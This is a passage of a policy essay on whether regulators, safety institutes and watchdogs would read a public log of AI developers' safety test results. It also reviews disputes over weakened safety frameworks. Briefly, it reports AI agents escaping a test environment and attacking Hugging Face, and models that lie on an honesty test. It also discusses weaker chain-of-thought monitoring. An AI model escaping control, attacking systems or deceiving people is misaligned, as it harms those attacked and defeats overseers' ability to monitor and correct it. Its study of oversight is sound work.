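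The model makes the strong assumptions that all the parties have the same costs and benefits, know how many others there are, and care only about their own payoffs. It also assumes that they choose at the same time and cannot talk to each other. Real watchdog groups can talk, and could divide the entries among themselves. Diekmann found a definite answer about what a rational player should do only in a version of the game with free communication.

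The model also counts an entry as safe once one party has read it. One reader is enough to catch a duplicated version number, but might easily miss a fault in a complicated safety test. Google TrustFabric recommends that several security companies check each PhoneCo update for malware. If AI test results need the same treatment, the model is too optimistic.

### What people do in experiments

People volunteer more often than the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once for real money. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost either €5 or €8. The theory predicts that less than 1% of people in a group of about a hundred will volunteer when it costs €5, but 21% did. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Groups of three did worst, with a volunteer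 in 67% of them when volunteering cost €5 and 41% when it cost €8. Only four groups were larger than 15, so the evidence on big groups is limited.

Two other experiments suggest that large groups cope better than the formula implies. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer at all. If people's choices are somewhat erratic, a bigger group is more likely to include someone who volunteers. *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020) offered nearly 2,800 online workers the chance to do a second round of a simple task, where one volunteer would earn a bonus for the whole team. Workers were less willing to do the second round than when their pay depended only on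 their own effort, so the chance to free-ride did affect them. But the size of the team, which went up to 400, made no difference.

Some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom and colleagues gave all but one member of each group $10 and asked for a volunteer to share with the person who had missed out. Between 15% and 36% of participants offered at the first possible moment, even though waiting might have let someone else pay. The share was highest when giving cost $1 and the experimenters announced the donors' names, and lowest when it cost $4 and nobody would know. Bergstrom and colleagues think such people help explain why Wikipedia and Linux have so many unpaid contributors. The same liking for helping may also explain why volunteers read through Fina's certificates.

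These results suggest that if a few hundred people can do an easy check on an AI safety log, such as comparing an approval date with a release date, some of them will probably do it without pay. But everyone in these experiments was able to do the task, which took minutes and cost a few euros or dollars at most. Very few people could judge a test of biological capabilities, and fewer still would have access to the model. If a fifth of those able to check a record did so, a hundred people would provide twenty readers, which is plenty, but five specialists would provide only one, who might not have time.

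### What changes if one party cares more than the rest

Someone is also more likely to check the records if one party has much more at stake than the others, or can read them with less effort. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) analyses this version of the game. In its most stable equilibrium, the strongest party always acts and everyone else leaves it to them, whatever the size of the group. A domain owner is an extreme case because it has far more at stake in its own certificates than any other reader.

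In another equilibrium, the strongest party is the least likely to act. Suppose the burden of reading an entry is a tenth of what detection is worth to Alice, and half of what it is worth to Bob. Alice is willing to leave an entry unread only if Bob is at least 90% likely to read it, while Bob needs only a 50% chance that Alice will. So they can settle into a pattern where Bob reads 90% of the time and Alice 50%. Przepiorka and Diekmann point out that this pattern is not evolutionarily stable, and their experiment suggests that people learn to avoid it.

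In that experiment, 252 students in Zurich played repeated rounds in which a thief could steal 50 units of money from each member of a group. Any victim could pay to recover everyone's money. When this cost every victim 25 units, they acted less often in groups of five than in groups of two. In other groups, it cost one victim 25 units and the rest 35, and the others came to rely on the victim with the lower cost. The lower-cost victims at first acted less often in the larger groups, but over time they acted about equally often in both group sizes.

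An AI safety log would therefore benefit greatly from one well-funded reader, as long as everyone knew who it was. But the other readers would then have a reason to stop checking the log. If the well-funded reader later lost its funding or became friendly with the developers, the log might go unread for some time before anyone noticed.

### The verifier's dilemma

So far, v has meant what a party gains when someone reads a false entry. A reader doesn't know in advance which entries are false, and most may be true. The verifier's dilemma is that checking isn't worth the effort when errors are rare, even though the system depends on someone checking.

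The term comes from research on cryptocurrencies. The computers that maintain a cryptocurrency's records, called miners, compete to add new entries and earn a reward when they succeed. They are also supposed to check each other's entries, but earn nothing for it. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) explain that a miner that spends much time checking will fall behind the others, while one that skips the checks may build on an invalid record and lose the reward. They attribute a July 2015 split in the Bitcoin record, which temporarily disrupted the network, to this problem.

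Teutsch and Reitwießner's system plants errors and offers prizes for finding them. They reject paying for each check because checkers would get the money whether or not they checked properly. They also reject paying only for each error found, which would reward proper checks but attract only people who expect to find errors.

The same reasoning applies to an AI safety log. Suppose a watchdog group values exposing a false entry at $200,000, and one entry in a hundred is false. The group has a one-in-four chance of recognising a false entry, and a regulator then has a one-in-two chance of acting on it. On average, reading an entry is worth $200,000 × 0.01 × 0.25 × 0.5 = $250. If reading it takes $1,000 of a specialist's time, the group will spend that time on something else. These numbers are invented, but they show how the domain owner's four advantages work together. Better knowledge raises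 the chance of recognising a false entry, a willing arbiter raises the chance of action, a larger stake raises the value of exposure, and a searchable name lowers the cost of checking. A domain owner may face fraud far more rarely than one time in a hundred, but checking an alert can still be worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

A log might lose readers during the years when it seems to be working best. If readers catch a few false entries and developers become more careful, the log will contain fewer errors, and readers will gain less from checking it. Some will then leave, which makes it safer to lie again.

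### Could a log deter developers even if few people read it?

A log might still do some good without regular readers, because a developer that makes a false entry has to worry about anyone who might read it later. Trillian's documentation gives the example of a claimant under pressure to make a false claim "just this one time". The claimant might give in if only one person would ever see the claim, but a public log keeps a permanent record of it. A log can also help investigators after an accident. DigiNotar's investigators would have benefited from a record that the intruder couldn't alter.

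Google TrustFabric concludes in its exercises that a log gives no confidence unless someone actively verifies all the entries and there is some recourse against bad ones. That seems too strong, since a tax authority deters some fraud even though it audits only a small share of returns. TrustFabric's own PhoneCo example also relies on occasional inspections to discourage the company from shipping malware.

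The risk of exposure deters lying if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of exposure, exceeds the gain. If a false entry lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $50 million, and the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty has to be more than $1 billion. A large fine or the loss of major customers might cost the developer that much, but a critical blog post would not.

Investigators would also have to compare the log entry, which records what the developer said, with the model, the test questions and the original results. If the log stored only fingerprints of these files, investigators could detect changes to them but could not recover deleted files. The developer would therefore have to keep the files for years, and someone would need the legal power to demand them. Investigating a certificate is simpler because the log contains the whole certificate.

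An investigation after the fact is also less useful if the harm is very large or cannot be undone. It might prevent another accident and lead to compensation for some victims of the first. But if model M helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, an accurate account of who had approved the model would do little for the people harmed.

Deterrence works only on people who know they are doing something wrong. If a script failed and recorded a low score for model M, the developer would not know the score was wrong and might never look at it again. Someone who read the record promptly could catch the mistake before release, but the threat of later punishment would do little, except perhaps make the developer check its scripts more carefully.

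## Would government safety institutes and regulators read the log?

To check that a model scored below a capability threshold, a reader would need the model, the test and people who understand the capability. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart often have all three, because developers let them test models before release. But neither can punish a developer for a false record. The main authorities that can, the European Commission and California's Attorney General, have had less access to the models.

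| Body | Access to models | What it could do about a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers | Inform ministers, publish its own findings |
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | By agreement with developers | Inform other agencies, publish its own findings |
| EU AI Office, part of the Commission | Can demand it since August 2026 | Seek fixes, fines or a recall |
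| California Attorney General | No right to test, but can subpoena documents | Sue for penalties and court orders |

### Institutes that can test but not punish

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests leading AI systems before release and informs policymakers about the risks. DSIT allocated it £66 million from its research budget for 2025/26. According to DSIT's annual report for that year, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

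No British law requires developers to hand over their models, yet the institute has sometimes gained access that regulators with legal powers have not. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly by May 2026. By then, the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but could not say whether it would get access. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to a different model.

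The American body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. A letter to congressional appropriators, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), puts CAISSI's share of NIST's $1.85 billion at $10 million, a small fraction of what the British institute gets.

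Even so, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This would help with an entry like the one about model M, since a tester can't tell what a model can do if it refuses every request.

Neither institute is responsible for checking what developers tell the public. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, assessing foreign systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Comparing system cards with the centre's own results is not on the list.

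### Who has to read what developers publish

California's SB 53 places its main publishing duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these companies must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report on each new or substantially changed model before deploying it.

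Developers send other information to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This includes summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months, and reports of critical safety incidents. They have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers file. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill's digest, so the public can't see them. The act doesn't require any official to read the frameworks and model reports that developers publish on their websites.

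In the EU, officials see much more than the public does. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission about them and reduce any systemic risks, meaning risks on the scale of a whole society. Most of these providers have signed a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply. Under its safety chapter, signatories send the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication would help people assess or reduce the risks. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed, but the Act still applies to it.

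The AI Office discusses the documents with developers in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as its "first tool of choice". Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to use formal powers if the dialogues fail. It can request information and access to models, require developers to reduce risks, ask them to withdraw models, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover.

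In the earlier example, where exposure was unlikely, only a penalty of more than $1 billion would outweigh a $50 million gain from lying. If a false entry counted as a breach of the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of $40 billion could face a fine of $1.2 billion. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which would not deter the lie even if exposure were certain, unless one false entry led to more than fifty violations.

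New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services would assess large developers and report every year. That could give some American officials an ongoing reason to read safety frameworks, though it is too early to know how closely they will read them.

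Illinois relies on external auditors instead. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's Senate Bill 315 as the first law in the country to require third-party safety audits, which are due to start in 2028. An external auditor could check whether the developer left its worst results out of the log, which other outsiders can't do. But the auditor would need to search the developer's test records freely, not just see a small sample as the auditors of certificate authorities do. California's Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors, which would help the public find out who does this work but not what they discover.

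The White House accord of September 2026, which Trump signed with executives from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also asks for outside assessments. The accord is voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The assessors' reports go to independent committees of the companies' own boards, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). These committees could compare the reports with a public log, but their members would be judging the companies they help to run.

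### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways legislators oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators review a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative, hoping to find or discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain, and they step in when someone does.

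McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had good reasons to prefer fire alarms. With patrols, Congress spends much of its time examining activity that nobody objects to, and misses any violation outside its sample. With fire alarms, other people do most of the searching at their own expense, and legislators can concentrate on the cases that upset voters. An agency that oversees AI developers has to make a similar choice about how to use its staff's time.

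The AI Office probably has enough staff to skim every entry and check a sample properly. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, with 34 in the team for regulation and compliance and 38 in the AI safety team. If an AI safety log grew by 4,000 entries a year, each member of the safety team would have about 105 to read, or two a week, which they could easily skim. But if a proper check took two days, checking every entry would take 8,000 working days a year, or about 36 people working on nothing else. Checking a random tenth of the entries would take about four people, which seems feasible for an office that expects to grow. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising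 general-purpose models by 2030.

The British and American institutes already test dozens of models without waiting for a complaint. But they examine the models themselves and use what developers publish about them as background reading at most.

Most of the official action against developers in 2026 has followed an alarm. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, subpoenaed the company in September and sued in November. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General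 Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also invited anyone who knew of similar incidents to contact his office.

SB 53 did little to bring this about. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack fell outside the law, presumably because a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. Bonta brought the case under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

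The complaint cites OpenAI's public statements as evidence. It says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and argues that these assurances were misleading. Bonta's lawyers had evidently read what OpenAI had published, but the case began with the attack. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the company has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the suit singles it out for something every major AI lab has found.

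European officials also learned some of what they know from outsiders. Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and they have filed reports. But in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told journalists that the Commission still lacked complete information and had heard about some cases through the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been. Virkkunen also said that developers were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, and they can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

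One official action did start because public documents were missing. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information under the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, more than 30 companies received one because they had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. This kind of check takes little work, because an official needs only a list of the companies that should have published something and can then look for gaps.

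A regulator could check an AI safety log in the same way if the rules specified what each developer had to log and when. It might notice that model M went on sale with no test of capability C on record. It would still miss a bad result that the developer left out of the log.

Watchdog groups have complained to California about developers' safety documents. But as of November 2026, no agency appears to have opened a case because its own staff read a published test result and doubted it. This may be due more to how new the agencies' powers are than to their habits. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, and the Commission's powers are newer still.

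### Why would a body with private access need a public log?

An institute that has just tested model M might see little point in reading the log, because it knows its own result and can phone the developer to ask about the rest.

But the developer may tell the public something different from what it tells the institute, and the institute could spot this cheaply because it has already done the hard part of the check. The watchdog group in the earlier example had only a one-in-four chance of recognising a false entry and needed $1,000 of a specialist's time, so reading wasn't worth it. An institute that had tested the model might have a three-in-four chance and need only an hour, at perhaps $100. With the other invented numbers unchanged, reading the entry would be worth $200,000 × 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.5 = $750, well above the $100 cost.

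A public log could also help bodies that can test models work with bodies that can punish developers. Suppose the British institute measured a score of 46% for model M, but the developer had logged 31%, which is below the 40% threshold. The institute couldn't fine anyone, but it could suggest that the AI Office look at that entry. The AI Office could then use its powers to demand the test records. Without a public entry, the developer might tell the two bodies different things in private, and they might never discover the conflict.

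Regulators may also get less from private channels than their powers suggest. California's complaint describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it refused to give details of them all. If a law had required OpenAI to log each incident when it happened, the office would have had a list to start from, though it would still have needed the subpoena to check whether the list was complete.

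The bigger doubt is whether an institute would publicly challenge a false entry. Developers provide models voluntarily, and an embarrassed developer could be slower to provide its next one. Losing access to a major developer's models would damage the institute's main work, while leaving a false entry alone would do the institute almost no harm unless something went wrong. Its staff might well raise the matter privately and accept a corrected entry. That would be useful, and an append-only log would preserve the original, but the public might never learn why the number had changed.

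Secrecy rules also make it harder for officials to disagree publicly with an entry. The American centre's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, where staff may have results that they can't discuss. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that it receives from companies. There are good reasons for this secrecy, especially when a test deals with weapons, but it means that an official could know an entry was false and be unable to explain how.

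Agencies that are used to secrecy can also become secretive about less sensitive work. NIST has a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that advises it on measuring AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* points out that the agency has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

Governments can also change what their institutes are for. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the 2025 overhaul of the American centre, Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The centre has kept testing models, but its leadership has been unstable. Its director resigned in 2026 after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed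 a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's advisers. A developer on good terms with the White House might reasonably doubt that the centre would contradict it in public.

The EU is less exposed to this problem because the Commission's powers rest on a statute. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself rather than rely only on developers' word, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But it can come under political pressure too. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Officials might hesitate to fine an American AI developer over a disputed test score.

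Giving someone a duty to read the log could reduce these weaknesses. A law could require an agency to check a random sample of entries each year and publish the number that failed. It could also protect an institute that reported a mismatch, for instance by requiring developers to provide access to their models, so that they couldn't retaliate by withholding it. California may move in this direction. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced plans for mandatory safety standards and oversight, and *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that the recommendations include ongoing oversight requirements for developers. The legislature would still have to enact these recommendations.

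An institute could also add its own entries. On the day it finished testing model M, it could log a fingerprint of its report without revealing the contents. If a minister or the developer later persuaded it to soften the findings, an inquiry that obtained the report could tell that someone had altered it. But the fingerprint would not warn customers about the model, and an inquiry would happen only if someone outside the institute became suspicious enough to ask for one.

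## What have watchdog groups and academics found by reading developers' safety documents?

That suspicion would have to come from people who read what developers publish. Safety frameworks and system cards contain much of what an AI safety log would, and no law makes anyone outside government read them, so their readership is a reasonable guide to whether people would read a log.

Watchdog groups and academics who read developers' safety documents closely have found promises that developers weakened without saying so, a model that seemed to break its maker's own limit, and a powerful update released with no published safety tests of its own. They found nearly all of this by comparing public documents. None of these findings shows that a developer published a false test result.

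### Changes between versions of a framework

In *Silent Revision*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how much readers can learn about a revision to a safety framework from the developer's own account of it. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered how the commitment bound the developer, for instance by moving a threshold or replacing "must" with "may".

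Zhu compared these changes with whatever the developer had published to explain the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. xAI had published no explanation for any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Zhu's strict standard required the developer's account to show that a commitment had changed and in which direction, and the accounts failed it for 64% of the changes. The lenient standard required only a mention of the commitment or the group it belonged to, and the accounts failed it for 30%.

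| Revision | Material changes | Not identified (strict) | Not identified (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 62% |
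| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold at AI that was "substantially accelerating" research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an illustration. A revision dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels. Outsiders could at least have argued about whether research had doubled in speed, but the new wording gives them much less to check.

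Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes. Developers were also less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict standard, they failed to identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

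A failure on either standard doesn't mean that the developer hid anything. Both versions were usually public, and the staff who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind. The percentages also depend on how finely Zhu divided the documents. When Zhu counted sections instead of single commitments, the strict figure fell from 64% to 49%. Zhu was the only person who classified the changes, and used language models for the first pass and the repeat checks. Changes that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others counted as weakenings. Without those mixed changes, the share of weakenings is 70%. Zhu also had no comparable figure for another industry, so 64% could be unusually high or normal.

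An append-only log would have made Zhu's research easier. Zhu had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three known versions. In nine cases a developer had replaced a file with a changed one without giving it a new version label, and two of those changes were material. The changelog in Anthropic's separate legal compliance document covers four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody can check the changelog against them.

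A log would keep every version, but readers would still have to work out which changes mattered. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of the seven revisions to its main framework, but not for the largest. That revision dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's announcement didn't mention the dropped commitment. California's SB 53 and the EU's code already require developers to explain their revisions. Zhu argues that developers should also have to list each material change and its direction.

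It can be hard to tell afterwards whether anyone noticed a particular change. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety practices, in April 2025, it published a list of twelve changes, but Zhu counted 42. OpenAI's list omitted a change to its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", which survived only as a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. On 18 April Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, published a review that called the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". His review shows that at least one outsider read the rewrite that month, but he could have judged it as a whole without comparing it line by line with the old version. It is unclear who first noticed the lost promise, or how soon.

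### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, an American non-profit, runs a public dashboard called Watchtower. It records changes to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, and cases where the group believes a company has broken its own rules. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

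The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. The model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first launch OpenAI was treating as "High" in cybersecurity, although the company did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

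Some of the group's evidence came from the system card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the group's account of its findings, Gallagher points out that OpenAI's introduction said it was activating the safeguards that go with a High rating. On page 29, OpenAI conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on stand-in tests.

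The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked the ability, since an older and weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for working unaided. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode sided with the group on the wording, writing on X that it "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher cites two other commentators who agreed, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler.

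California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, took no public position. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. It is still unclear whether it investigated. He sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, but under laws older than SB 53, and the argument about the framework's wording appears unresolved.

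The press reported the allegation within about a week of the release, whereas Fina's false certificates went unnoticed in the logs for a year and a half. The group didn't need access to the model because it could work from OpenAI's own documents.

But the argument soon came to depend on what the model could do, and only OpenAI had evidence of that. A log would have preserved the framework and the system card without settling what "in conjunction with" meant. Trillian's rule that claims must be understandable without extra context would have helped more. If OpenAI had written before the release that the safeguards applied to models able to work alone for, say, eight hours, there would have been less to argue about, though outsiders would still have needed a test result they could trust.

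### Other gaps that the group found

The clearest contradiction on Gallagher's list involves xAI. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that losing control of a model is, if anything, a bigger risk when the model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

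A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just within the limit. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether xAI made the model more honest or just adjusted the model or the test until the score met the limit.

With Google, the problem was a missing document. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance", so the group asked whether it had published any. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied, then later added that further tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher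 infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model, which is plausible but unproven.

The group noticed this gap because Google announced a benchmark score that showed the jump in performance. Without that announcement, outsiders would have had little reason to ask for new safety tests.

Anthropic's case shows that a reader also has to know which document to read. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner than Anthropic's main policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic is therefore legally bound only by vague promises, since the detailed ones are voluntary. Someone who followed only the binding document would have missed the February 2026 revision of the main policy, which dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its own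 safety requirements. A law creating an AI safety log might need to cover both kinds of document.

### What the scorecards found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about extreme risks from AI, compares many companies at once in its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that the previous edition covered eight companies and gave few grades above a C.

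The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems reached certain danger thresholds. Their conclusion agrees with Zhu's finding that developers mostly weaken their commitments, but it is not fully independent evidence because they relied largely on the same public documents.

The institute also sent the companies a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer, so some low grades may partly reflect a lack of information. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers add their own safeguards. The institute and several of its reviewers were already known for worrying about advanced AI. That concern may be why they read the documents, but it also gives companies a reason to dismiss the grades. A domain owner's complaint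 is harder to dismiss because it concerns a fact rather than a judgement.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index leaves less room for judgement because it scores companies only on whether they have disclosed particular facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall is somewhat hard to interpret because the researchers had changed many of their questions and added new companies. But some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but did not in 2025.

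Companies tended to publish safety test results without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, although a model may do well simply because it has already seen the questions. The index has had some influence on what companies publish. For the 2024 edition, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Max Tegmark, who is not a neutral judge because he chairs the Future of Life Institute, claims that its survey is also affecting discussions inside companies.

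*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines a single safety method in more depth. Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A developer can scan this text for signs that the model is planning something harmful, but this works only if the text is readable and reflects how the model reached its answer.

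Davies and Bearman chose five things that developers should disclose:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw text, along with relevant details of the model's design;
- how easily a person can follow the text;
- how well it matches the model's actual reasoning;
- how much harmful behaviour the monitoring system misses;
- how much better the system works with the text than with a record of the model's actions alone.

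A review of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published found that none of them covered all five items. At least one developer had reported on each item, so the missing information was possible to provide.

Most of the published figures came from the developers' private tests, which outsiders would find difficult to replicate. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that evaluators working inside the companies, or an independent body set up to verify such claims, repeat the audit with deeper access.

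They also describe the reaction when OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The disclosure drew heavy criticism, including from a US senator, but OpenAI still released the model. Outsiders knew about the problem because OpenAI had told them. If criticism falls mainly on developers that admit to problems, others may publish less or choose tests that make their models look better.

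### Could any of these readers detect a false test result?

The cases above are evidence that outsiders can spot changes, omissions and contradictions without access to the models. In each case, though, there were questions they could not answer from the documents.

| Case | What readers compared | What they could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weakened promise on outside access | Two versions of the framework and OpenAI's list of changes | Why OpenAI left it off the list |
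| Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI's framework and the model's honesty score | Whether the limit covered coding models |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's framework and system card | Whether the model could work alone for long periods |
| Deep Think | Google's framework, benchmark scores and a later model card | Which model was running, and what Google had tested |

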